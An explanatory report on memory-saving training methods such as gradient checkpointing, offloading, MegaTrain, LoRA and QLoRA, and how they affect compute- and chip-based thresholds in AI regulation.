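# Memory-saving training methods and hardware-based thresholds for AI oversight

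## What do compute thresholds count, and where does memory come in?

Memory-saving training methods let a developer train or retrain a large AI model on far fewer chips than its size would ordinarily require. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which an existing or proposed law requires the developer to report, test or stop. Governments have tried to find risky AI development through its physical inputs, and large collections of expensive chips are hard to hide. If the same work fits on a handful of chips, or on one, a rule written for large collections may miss it, and how much it misses depends on what it counts.

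A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer multiplies with encoded text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts every weight to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller, selected set of texts. A developer may use it to specialize the model or train it to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else may use it to train the model to stop refusing. Fine-tuning is one form of post-training, and another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the program adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.

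Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and continue training it without paying for pretraining again. Nearly all of this training runs on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many multiplications at once. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company NVIDIA released in 2022. NVIDIA has since released faster chips.

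### Hardware, work and rented capacity

"Compute" can mean the hardware or the work it does. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the number of operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, a chip's performance is the car's speed. The units are easy to confuse. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a run's training compute is its total number of FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or set of chips works.

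A compute threshold covers a model once its training has taken more than a stated number of operations, on whatever machine. A capacity threshold places a duty on anyone who owns or assembles enough hardware, measured in chips, FLOP/s or memory, even if nobody has yet trained anything on it. Many developers rent their chips, though, so other rules cover how much capacity a cloud provider supplies to one customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, depends on whether a foreign data center gives companies from China and certain other countries a "significant volume of computing power". Rules about rented capacity usually need customer checks, which require the provider to find out who is renting.

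*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for counting the operations in a training run. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, while the EU's AI Act counts all the operations that went into the model before its release. This difference matters to someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model, because under the Act's method their count may start from a total that is already very large instead of from zero.

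### Operations, and the time they take

Every training run draws on two budgets. For the first, operations, a simple formula has served since 2020:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, making two operations. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. This takes about four operations per weight, twice as many as the forward pass, because the program calculates gradients both for the weights and for the intermediate results that link each layer of the model to the one before.

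*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this count but explicitly leaves out the computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, because this part is small when the model's internal width is much greater than a twelfth of that length. For a width of 8,192, which is typical of a model with about 70 billion parameters, a twelfth of the length equals the width only at around 98,000 tokens. The formula therefore suits ordinary training texts but undercounts the computation for training on very long ones.

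The formula also agrees with published budgets. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how best to divide a fixed number of operations between model size and data, lists 6.88 × 10^23 operations for training a model with 67 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.8 × 10^23. For a trillion parameters and 26.5 trillion tokens, both give 1.59 × 10^26.

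*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the same approximation and extends it to reinforcement learning. The model first generates answers, which requires a forward pass of about two operations per weight for each token. A second, frozen model then processes the answers for comparison, which requires another two. The ordinary training step adds six, so each generated token requires about ten operations per weight instead of six.

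The word "active" matters in the formula because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, uses as many operations per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

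The time a training run takes is its total operations divided by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves in practice. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, which the examples below also assume, it completes about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.4 × 10^19 per day. Using more chips shortens the run but doesn't change the total number of operations.

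### Where the data sits

The second budget is memory. A computer for AI work has three main places to keep data. Accelerator memory sits right beside the processor on the AI chip and is usually of a type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Host memory belongs to the computer's ordinary processor. Disk, in practice a solid-state drive, is the cheapest and slowest. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, which describes a system for training large models on a single GPU, give typical figures for a server with NVIDIA's H200 chip:

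| Place | Size | Speed | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (one H200) | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | about $20 |
| Host memory | 2,000–4,000 GB | about 200 GB/s | $5–12 |
| Disk | over 10,000 GB | 5–14 GB/s | about $0.10 |

Data in host memory must also cross a link to reach the chip, and on this server the link carries at most 128 GB/s. Reading 840 GB once takes under a fifth of a second from accelerator memory, nearly seven seconds at best from host memory, and one to three minutes from disk. A training run rereads its weights for every batch, many thousands of times in all, so developers have usually kept everything in accelerator memory and bought more chips when it ran out.

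The training state has to be kept in memory. Each weight takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format, and its gradient takes another 2. The optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights, needs memory too. The common choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, to smooth out noise and choose a suitable step size for each weight. Each average is a 32-bit number that takes 4 bytes, so the two add 8. The total is 12 bytes per parameter, which Yuan and colleagues treat as the minimum.

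The older and more common figure is 16 bytes. *ZeRO* (2019), the paper behind a widely used method of dividing training state among chips, arrived at it by counting 12 bytes for the optimizer where Yuan and colleagues count 8. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists the extra 4 bytes as a 32-bit master copy of the weights. A typical training step changes a weight by a tiny fraction, and a 16-bit number is often too coarse to register the change, so the updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy. Both figures assume Adam with 32-bit averages. An optimizer that stores less, or stores it in fewer bits, needs less memory.

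The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters alone fill 140 GB, so two H100s with 80 GB each can hold it for answering questions. Training it takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB, which requires at least eleven H100s. With the 32-bit master copy, the state grows to 1,120 GB, which exactly fills fourteen. Either way, training needs more than the eight H100s in a standard server, or node.

Even those numbers are too low for a real run, because they leave out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Activations grow with the amount of text in each batch, so no fixed number of bytes per parameter covers them. *ZeRO* gives GPT-2 as an example, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 GB and its training state, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes up 24 GB, but it could not be trained on a 32 GB GPU with the standard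 software of the time.

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory relative to their compute than dense models do. Only the active parameters count toward the number of operations, but all the parameters must be stored because any of them may be needed for the next token. The trillion-parameter model above, with 50 billion active, takes little compute to run for its size, but its training state is 12,000 GB, which would fill the memory of 150 H100s.

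### Why the two budgets part company

The number of training operations depends on the number of tokens, but the size of the training state does not. A developer who fine-tunes every weight of a model therefore needs as much memory for training state as the one who pretrained it, although fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the operations. The calculation below for the 70-billion-parameter model assumes 15 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 million, the length of several hundred novels, for fine-tuning.

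| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Time on one H100 at 40 percent, if memory were no obstacle | about 500 years | about 30 hours |
| Training state at 12 bytes per parameter | 840 GB | 840 GB |
| H100s needed to hold it | 11 | 11 |

A single chip could do the arithmetic of this fine-tuning run in little more than a day, but it doesn't have enough memory. Memory-saving methods get around this by moving training state to host memory or disk, storing it in fewer bits, training a small set of added weights in place of the originals, or discarding activations and recalculating them later. All of them reduce the accelerator memory needed, some by a factor of ten or more. They change the number of operations much less. Recalculating activations adds up to one more forward pass, or about two operations for every six, which raises the total by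 up to roughly a third. Freezing the original weights saves about the same number of operations because their gradients are no longer calculated.

The methods therefore change very little for pretraining. A 500-year training run is impractical, so developers need thousands of chips for speed, and those chips together have ample memory. The methods matter for fine-tuning open-weight models, where the model is large but training takes few operations. They should barely affect the result of a rule that counts operations, but they may change the result of a rule that counts chips if its limit is close to the number of chips previously needed for their memory.

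### TPP and the H100-equivalent

Limits on hardware need a common measure, since chips differ and a manufacturer can quote several speeds for the same one. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, and its present form comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the office in the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It defines TPP as

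TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the bit length is that of the numbers going into the multiplication. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Speeds on datasheets normally include that doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet speed, in trillions, by the number of bits.

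NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explained under an earlier table of specifications that the asterisk marks speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by weights that have been set to zero in a fixed pattern. Speeds without sparsity are half as high. The export rule counts only this dense speed, which is about 990 trillion operations per second for the H100. Multiplying it by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800.

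The same chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, but its TPP is unchanged because the bit length is halved. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. If the formats give different results, the highest counts, so an exporter can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting a different number format.

An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 is 0.3 of an H100-equivalent, and one with a TPP of 21,000 is about 1.3. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) used the 21,000 limit in January 2026 to decide which chips may be exported to China more easily.

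Neither measure accounts for memory. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. The 840 GB in the example therefore fits on six H200s instead of eleven H100s, so the smallest set of chips that can hold the run has little more than half the total TPP. Adding two terabytes of host memory to a server does not change its TPP either. The January 2026 rule also limits the speed of the memory attached to a chip, but not the amount of memory.

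### The 2023 executive order

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first government rule to put such numbers into force. It included a compute threshold, a capacity threshold and a duty on cloud providers. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official gazette, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The report covered the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

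Separately, anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI, housed in one data center and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second. Both sets of numbers were interim values that the Secretary of Commerce was to replace and keep up to date.

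A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization, would reach the other main threshold, 10^26 total operations, in 29 days. Such a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. But the order did not specify a bit length, and half as many chips reach the same speed using dense 8-bit operations. Measuring in TPP, which the Commerce Department had put into its export rule only days before, would have removed this discrepancy.

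The cloud provisions directed the department to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained a large model, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. For these rules, the interim definition of a large model required both a training run of more than 10^26 operations and a cluster of the stated size in a single data center. A foreign customer who spread the same run over several smaller sites would not have met this definition.

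Memory-saving methods make no difference to whether fine-tuning crosses thresholds this large. The eleven H100s in the example have about one nine-thousandth of the reportable cluster capacity, and the fine-tuning run takes less than a millionth of 10^26 operations. The order would not have covered the run on eleven chips or on one. The biological threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, which one ordinary node of eight H100s can complete in about a year. A later provision directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks of people fine-tuning models with openly available weights or removing their safeguards, and to report to the president, but it set no numerical threshold for those risks.

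President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, takes a different approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it calls for a classified benchmarking process that identifies "covered frontier models" by their ability in cyber operations, and it asks their developers to submit to a voluntary review before release.

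## How do gradient checkpointing and offloading fit a large model onto one GPU?

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 840 GB for its training state alone, but one H100 has 80 GB. Gradient checkpointing and offloading can get such a model onto a single GPU while still training every weight. Gradient checkpointing discards most of the activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. Offloading keeps the training state in host memory or on disk and moves it to the GPU piece by piece. Researchers had used both methods on language models by 2021. In 2026 several groups combined them so that one GPU could train models with more than 100 billion parameters.

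### Gradient checkpointing

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights and passes the result to the next. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. Ordinary training software keeps each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer.

Suppose a model has 64 layers and the activations of each fill one unit of memory. At the end of the forward pass, ordinary training has 64 units in memory. Gradient checkpointing with eight blocks of eight layers works as follows:

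1. In the forward pass, the program stores only the output of each block. These eight outputs are the checkpoints. It discards everything in between.
2. The backward pass begins with the last block. The program takes the checkpoint in front of that block, runs the block's eight layers forward again and this time keeps all their activations.
3. It calculates the gradients for those eight layers, discards their activations and moves on to the block before.

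The program never stores more than eight checkpoints and one recomputed block, which makes 16 units instead of 64. But nearly every layer runs forward twice, which adds the extra third of operations mentioned earlier and brings the total to about eight per weight for each token instead of six. The gradients stay the same because the program is repeating an earlier calculation.

For n layers in k equal blocks,

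memory ≈ k + n/k

This is smallest when k is the square root of n, which makes it 2√n. A model with four times as many layers then needs only twice the memory for activations. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) derived this result in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* and wrote a planner that chooses the checkpoints automatically. For a 1,000-layer image-recognition network, they cut the memory from 48 GB to 7 GB. Their runs on a single GPU took about 30 percent longer, close to the predicted third. They also showed that repeatedly splitting each block into smaller ones can make memory grow only with the logarithm of n. For 64 layers that would be about six units, but the program would have to repeat parts of the forward pass several times, and they did not expect this version to be common.

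Chen and colleagues' paper introduced gradient checkpointing as a general method for neural networks, but the idea is older. They credit it to research on automatic differentiation, which is the use of software to calculate derivatives. According to *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017), Martens and Sutskever had already used square-root spacing to train recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

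Developers of large language models often store one checkpoint per layer instead of one per block of layers. This works because a checkpoint contains only a layer's input, which is much smaller than the intermediate results inside the layer. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80 layers, training on 32 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. Its activations would take up about 2 TB, but the checkpoints need only 0.05 TB, about a fortieth as much. The training state is then the main obstacle.

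### Offloading before 2026

Data in host memory has to cross a slow link to reach the GPU, so designing an offloading method means choosing what to move and how often.

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) divides each training step between the GPU and the CPU according to how much arithmetic each part requires. The work in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the batch, whereas the optimizer updates each weight once per batch, regardless of the number of tokens. A CPU is far too slow for the passes but can handle the update. The method therefore keeps the 16-bit weights on the GPU and moves the gradients, Adam's averages, the 32-bit master copy of the weights and the update itself to the CPU and its memory. For each weight, the GPU sends a 2-byte gradient and receives a 2-byte updated weight. Ren and colleagues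 proved that no scheme that offloads a whole component of the training state can transfer less data.

The GPU now stores 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. On a 32 GB NVIDIA V100, this raised the largest trainable model from 1.4 billion parameters to 13 billion. The larger model's weights alone take up 26 GB, so ZeRO-Offload had nearly reached its limit on that GPU. On an 80 GB H100, the same method can only train models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter model still doesn't fit.

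ZeRO-Infinity, from the same year, removed this limit by also allowing the weights to be stored in host memory or on disk. With it, Rajbhandari and colleagues could fine-tune a trillion-parameter model on one server with 16 V100s. Earlier methods needed 800 V100s just to hold a model of that size. They pointed out that even fine-tuning OpenAI's smaller GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took more than eight such servers to hold the training state, although one server had enough computing power to finish in a reasonable time. In 2021, memory already determined how many chips fine-tuning needed, and a published method could already reduce that number.

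When a system combines offloading with checkpointing, each weight crosses the link to the GPU three times per batch, for the forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass. Its gradient crosses once in the other direction. At 2 bytes per crossing, that makes 8 bytes per parameter. The GPU performs eight operations per parameter for every token in the batch, so the number of operations per byte moved equals the number of tokens in the batch. With a larger batch, the GPU therefore does more computation for each transfer.

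Adam's averages stay in CPU memory because sending them to the GPU and back would require about four times the bandwidth. Rajbhandari and colleagues considered the 12 GB/s link between one GPU and its host too slow for training at scale. They divided each layer among many GPUs, letting each GPU's link carry part of it at the same time, which doesn't help someone with a single GPU.

### How MegaTrain trains one batch

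MegaTrain, which Yuan and colleagues published in April 2026, is built for that single GPU. The whole training state stays in host memory, and the GPU has only the layers it is working on. One training step goes like this:

1. The program copies the first layer's weights to the GPU. The GPU runs the batch through the layer, and the program frees the space the weights occupied. It repeats this for each following layer and stores a checkpoint of the activations every few layers.
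2. After the last layer, the GPU compares the predictions with the actual text and calculates the error. The program sends the output layer's gradients to host memory.
3. The backward pass starts with the last block of layers. The program streams the block's weights in again, in forward order, and the GPU recomputes the activations from the nearest checkpoint.
4. The same weights then arrive a third time, in reverse order. The GPU calculates each layer's gradients, and the program immediately sends them to host memory and frees the space. It then moves to the block before.
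5. The ordinary processor updates the weights with Adam. It works in the background as gradients arrive, while the GPU continues with earlier layers.

The program keeps two sets of buffers so that the next layer's weights can load while the GPU computes with the current ones. When Yuan and colleagues turned off this double buffering, speed fell by 31 percent, from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

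MegaTrain also replaces part of the usual training software. PyTorch, the most common framework, records the whole forward pass as a graph and is designed to keep all the weights on the GPU until the backward pass ends. MegaTrain instead keeps a few empty layer templates on the GPU and attaches each layer's weights to a template when they arrive.

With gradient checkpointing and offloading, the GPU memory needed no longer depends on how many layers the model has. In one test, Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 layers to 180 (7.6 billion parameters to 43 billion) without allocating more GPU memory, though speed dropped by a fifth. Wider layers do need more GPU memory, because the GPU has to hold at least one complete layer and its working data. Host memory has to grow with the size of the whole model.

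### When the transfers cost no time

Streaming slows training down only if the GPU has to wait. To avoid waiting in the forward pass, the program must move a layer's weights in no more time than the GPU takes to compute the layer before:

2 bytes × parameters in the layer ÷ link speed ≤ 2 operations × parameters in the layer × tokens ÷ GPU speed

The parameters cancel, leaving

tokens in the batch ≥ GPU speed ÷ link speed

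with the GPU's speed in operations per second and the link's in bytes per second.

The largest dense model in the MegaTrain tests has 72 billion parameters in 80 layers, or about 0.9 billion parameters (1.8 GB) per layer. The server's link is older than the 128 GB/s type described earlier and carries about 26 GB/s in practice, so a layer takes about 70 milliseconds to arrive. If the GPU works at 250 trillion operations per second, roughly what MegaTrain sustained on a 32-billion-parameter model, it can process about 9,700 tokens through one layer in that time. A batch of 10,000 tokens therefore keeps the GPU busy for about as long as the next layer takes to arrive, while a batch of 1,000 takes 7 milliseconds and leaves the GPU idle for the other 63.

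A batch of ten thousand tokens, such as ten texts of a thousand tokens each, is not unusual for fine-tuning. A faster GPU on the same link needs a larger batch. An H100 at 40 percent utilization, as assumed in the earlier examples, would need about 15,000 tokens. A faster link reduces the batch size needed. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, joined by a link with a total bandwidth of 900 GB/s across both directions, and a 1.8 GB layer can cross it in about 4 milliseconds.

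Checkpointing makes room for these batches. By the formula in *ZeRO-Infinity*, ten thousand tokens in a model of this width produce at least 1.3 GB of activations per layer, or more than 100 GB over 80 layers. Storing them all would take up most of an H200's memory. With checkpointing, the GPU stores only 0.16 GB per layer, or 13 GB in total, and recomputes the other activations.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to stream. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so nearly all the weights have to cross the link. But each token uses only some of the experts, so the GPU does less work per byte it receives. If a twentieth of the weights are active for each token, as in the trillion-parameter example, the batch has to be twenty times larger, or about 200,000 tokens, to keep the GPU busy.

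The CPU can also slow training, because it has to finish updating each layer before the GPU needs the new weights or the buffer space. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang, 2026) reports timings from a desktop PC training a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the backward pass took 170 milliseconds per layer, while sending out the gradients took 22 milliseconds and updating the weights took 175, so the GPU finished first and had to wait. With 32 texts, the backward pass took 340 milliseconds, and the transfer and update together took 220. On this machine, the batch had to contain around 20,000 tokens for the GPU's work to cover the transfer and update completely, and most of the delay came from the CPU's update rather than the transfer.

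### What MegaTrain achieved

Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. The training state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.44 TB in total, so it only just fits in host memory.

The MegaTrain paper compares the system's speed mainly with that of ZeRO-3 offloading, a later version of ZeRO-Offload that can also keep the weights in host memory. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second, excluding operations repeated for checkpointing.

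| GPU and host memory | Parameters | MegaTrain | ZeRO-3 offloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 (96 GB), 480 GB host | 14 billion | 264 | about 143 |
| GH200 (96 GB), 480 GB host | 32 billion | over 250 | out of memory |
| A100 (80 GB), 600 GB host | 14 billion | 122 | 10 |
| A100 (80 GB), 600 GB host | 32 billion | 114 | out of memory |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB), 251 GB host | 7 billion | 35 | 27 |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB), 251 GB host | 14 billion | 30 | out of memory |

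The headline result, 1.84 times the speed of ZeRO-3 offloading at 14 billion parameters, was measured on a GH200, which has an unusually fast CPU-GPU link. The 120-billion-parameter test used an H200 with a much slower link.

On the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, MegaTrain processed 341 tokens per second with the 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the earlier example of fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days. The A100 and RTX 3090 have ordinary links, so the method doesn't depend on special hardware.

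It is unclear how large MegaTrain's advantage over older software is. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports outside tests that compare its own system with MegaTrain and ZeRO-Offload on machines with several GPUs. On eight A800s, a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, ZeRO-Offload processed 5,478 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model and MegaTrain processed 5,396. ZeRO-Offload was also slightly ahead on four H100s with a 14-billion-parameter model. MegaTrain was faster on four RTX 4090s and with mixture-of-experts models.

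These tests do not settle how the two compare on one GPU, because MegaTrain's multi-GPU mode sends every layer separately to each GPU, which multiplies the traffic from a single host. Still, the contrast between a twelvefold lead on one A100 and a tie on eight A800s suggests that the result depends heavily on how the testers configured the older software. The evidence that MegaTrain can train models for which the older software runs out of memory is stronger than the evidence for any particular speed ratio.

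To test accuracy, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematics problems, using 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. The model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.47 percent of the test problems correctly before training, 88.99 percent after training with MegaTrain, and 88.91 percent after ordinary training on the GPU. There was no ordinary training run at 14 billion parameters, so MegaTrain could be compared only with other offloading systems. It reached 92.52 percent at that size, and ZeRO-3 offloading reached 92.41 percent.

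Equal accuracy is expected, because moving numbers between memories doesn't change the arithmetic. The test mainly checks for programming errors. MetaMathQA's problems are rewritten versions of problems from two older collections, so a random split probably puts variants of the same problem in both the training and test sets. That would raise the scores, but it should affect every system alike.

Yuan and colleagues give no accuracy results for the 120-billion-parameter model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, or for the largest dense model, which had 72 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts, so each token takes far less computation than in a dense model of that size. The accuracy results they do give all come from training on this one mathematics dataset.

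The MegaTrain paper's title also includes the term "full precision", which usually means 32-bit numbers. In this paper, it means that the weights are unquantized 16-bit numbers and Adam's averages are 32-bit.

The host-memory figures also call for caution when planning a machine. Yuan and colleagues report 104 GB of host memory for the 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090, but their own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter comes to 168 GB, so the reported figure can't include the complete training state. Yang and colleagues measured about 227 GB for MegaTrain on four RTX 4090s with a model of only 8 billion parameters, more than twice the theoretical minimum.

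### Related systems

In February, *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) described a direct predecessor to MegaTrain with the same training step, 120-billion-parameter result and accuracy figures. All three researchers also worked on MegaTrain, so the two papers amount to one body of evidence.

SlideFormer, the system behind the RTX 4090 timings above, comes from a different group and achieves a similar result. Yang reports fine-tuning models of up to 123 billion parameters on one RTX 4090. The largest, Mistral Large, is a dense model, which makes it a harder case than MegaTrain's mixture of experts. SlideFormer also uses host memory more efficiently. The processor no longer needs a layer's gradients after updating that layer, so all the layers can share one gradient buffer. SlideFormer also makes the 16-bit weights from the 32-bit master copy just before sending them to the GPU. The permanent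 state therefore takes about 12 bytes per parameter, as in MegaTrain, but includes the more precise master copy.

On a PC with 256 GB of host memory, SlideFormer could train models of up to 24 billion parameters without losing speed. By also moving Adam's values and the activations to disk, it could reach 90 billion. Using the disk for everything it supports reduced host memory use by 60 to 80 percent and speed by 30 to 50 percent, and adding more drives recovered some of the speed. SlideFormer never puts the weights on disk, because the GPU would have to wait for the drive in every pass. Yang used synthetic data for the speed tests and did not test the accuracy of the trained models, so the results don't show how well such a model learns.

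SlideDP, which the SlideFormer group published with others in September 2026, extends the method to several GPUs in one machine. GPUs that share a host compete for its memory and processor. On the A800 server, one GPU alone received weights at 15.6 GB/s, but two at once received only 8.7 GB/s each. SlideDP reduces the traffic by summing the gradients on the GPUs and sending only the total to the host. If the GPUs have fast links to each other, it can also send each GPU only part of a layer and have the GPUs exchange the parts.

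Yang and colleagues used this system to fine-tune every weight of a dense 72-billion-parameter model on a workstation with four RTX 4090s and 1 TB of host memory. The four cards have 96 GB of memory in total, less than the 144 GB the model's weights take up. On four H100s, SlideDP trained a 14-billion-parameter model 11 percent faster than ordinary training that keeps everything on the GPUs. The comparison uses each method's best batch size, and offloading leaves room for a much larger batch. Offloading can therefore cause almost no slowdown when the batch is large enough. Over 200 training steps, the error differed from that of the ordinary run by less than 0.001.

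### Optimizers that need less memory

Developers can also shrink the training state by changing the optimizer. 8-bit Adam stores each of Adam's two averages in one byte instead of four, which reduces the total from 12 bytes per parameter to about 6, so the 70-billion-parameter model would need six H100s instead of eleven. GaLore (2024) compresses each layer's gradients into a much smaller matrix and keeps averages only for that matrix. *ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) trains a changing subset of the weights at a time. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 13.72 GB of GPU memory and a 70-billion-parameter model on two 80 GB H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Gradient-free methods skip the backward pass. They shift all the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, measure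 the error each time, and move the weights a little toward the side with the lower error. This takes hardly more memory than using the model to answer questions, but each step provides so little information about how to improve the weights that training usually needs many more steps and can use more operations than an ordinary run.

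## How do adapters and quantized fine-tuning shrink the job, and what do they give up?

Gradient checkpointing and offloading still train every weight of a model. An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen. Quantization stores those frozen weights in fewer bits. Together they let a single H100 hold the 70-billion-parameter example model, which otherwise needs eleven H100s, without using host memory. Freezing and rounding the weights restricts what the model can learn, whereas offloading leaves the arithmetic unchanged. How much this restriction matters depends on the amount of training data and the kind of training.

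### How LoRA works

The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

W stays frozen. B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, so their product, BA, has the same shape as W and the program can add it to W as a correction. r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

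A product like BA is the sum of r simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. An arbitrary correction to a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns could need 8,192 of them. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning needs very few, and on GPT-3 they got good results with a rank of one or two.

That matrix has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, weights. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 weights each, so LoRA trains about 262,000 weights in place of 67 million, or 0.4 percent. The frozen weights need no gradients and no optimizer values. At the 12 bytes per trained parameter used so far, the memory for this one matrix is:

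| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 134 MB | 134 MB |
| Gradients and Adam's averages for them | 671 MB | none |
| Adapter with its gradients and averages | none | 3 MB |
| Total | 805 MB | 137 MB |

If every matrix in the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks in the same proportion, the adapter has about 270 million weights and takes up 3.3 GB, including its gradients and averages. The total falls from 840 GB to about 143 GB, nearly all of it frozen weights. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-3, where memory use fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each.

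The number of operations falls much less. Of the six operations per weight for each token, LoRA removes only the two that calculate the weight's own gradient. Training must still pass the gradients for the intermediate results back through the frozen matrices, because the adapters in earlier layers depend on them. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, counts 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token for full fine-tuning of a square matrix of width N and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA. With N at 8,192 and r at 16, that makes about 4.02 operations per weight instead of 6. Gradient checkpointing uses up that saving. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a rise from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each V100 with LoRA, which shortens a run by a quarter.

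After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Keeping the adapter separate instead saves storage when the developer needs many versions of the model. A rank-4 adapter that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, so a hundred specialized versions would need about 354 GB in total instead of 35 TB.

### QLoRA and 4-bit weights

The frozen weights now account for almost all the memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) stores each of them in 4 bits instead of 16. The method takes the weights in blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels, the most that 4 bits can distinguish. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. In tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, this spacing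 preserved text prediction much better than evenly spaced 4-bit integers did.

Each block of 64 weights needs its own scaling constant. A 32-bit constant adds half a bit per weight, so QLoRA quantizes the constants too, which cuts the overhead to about an eighth of a bit per weight. This saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

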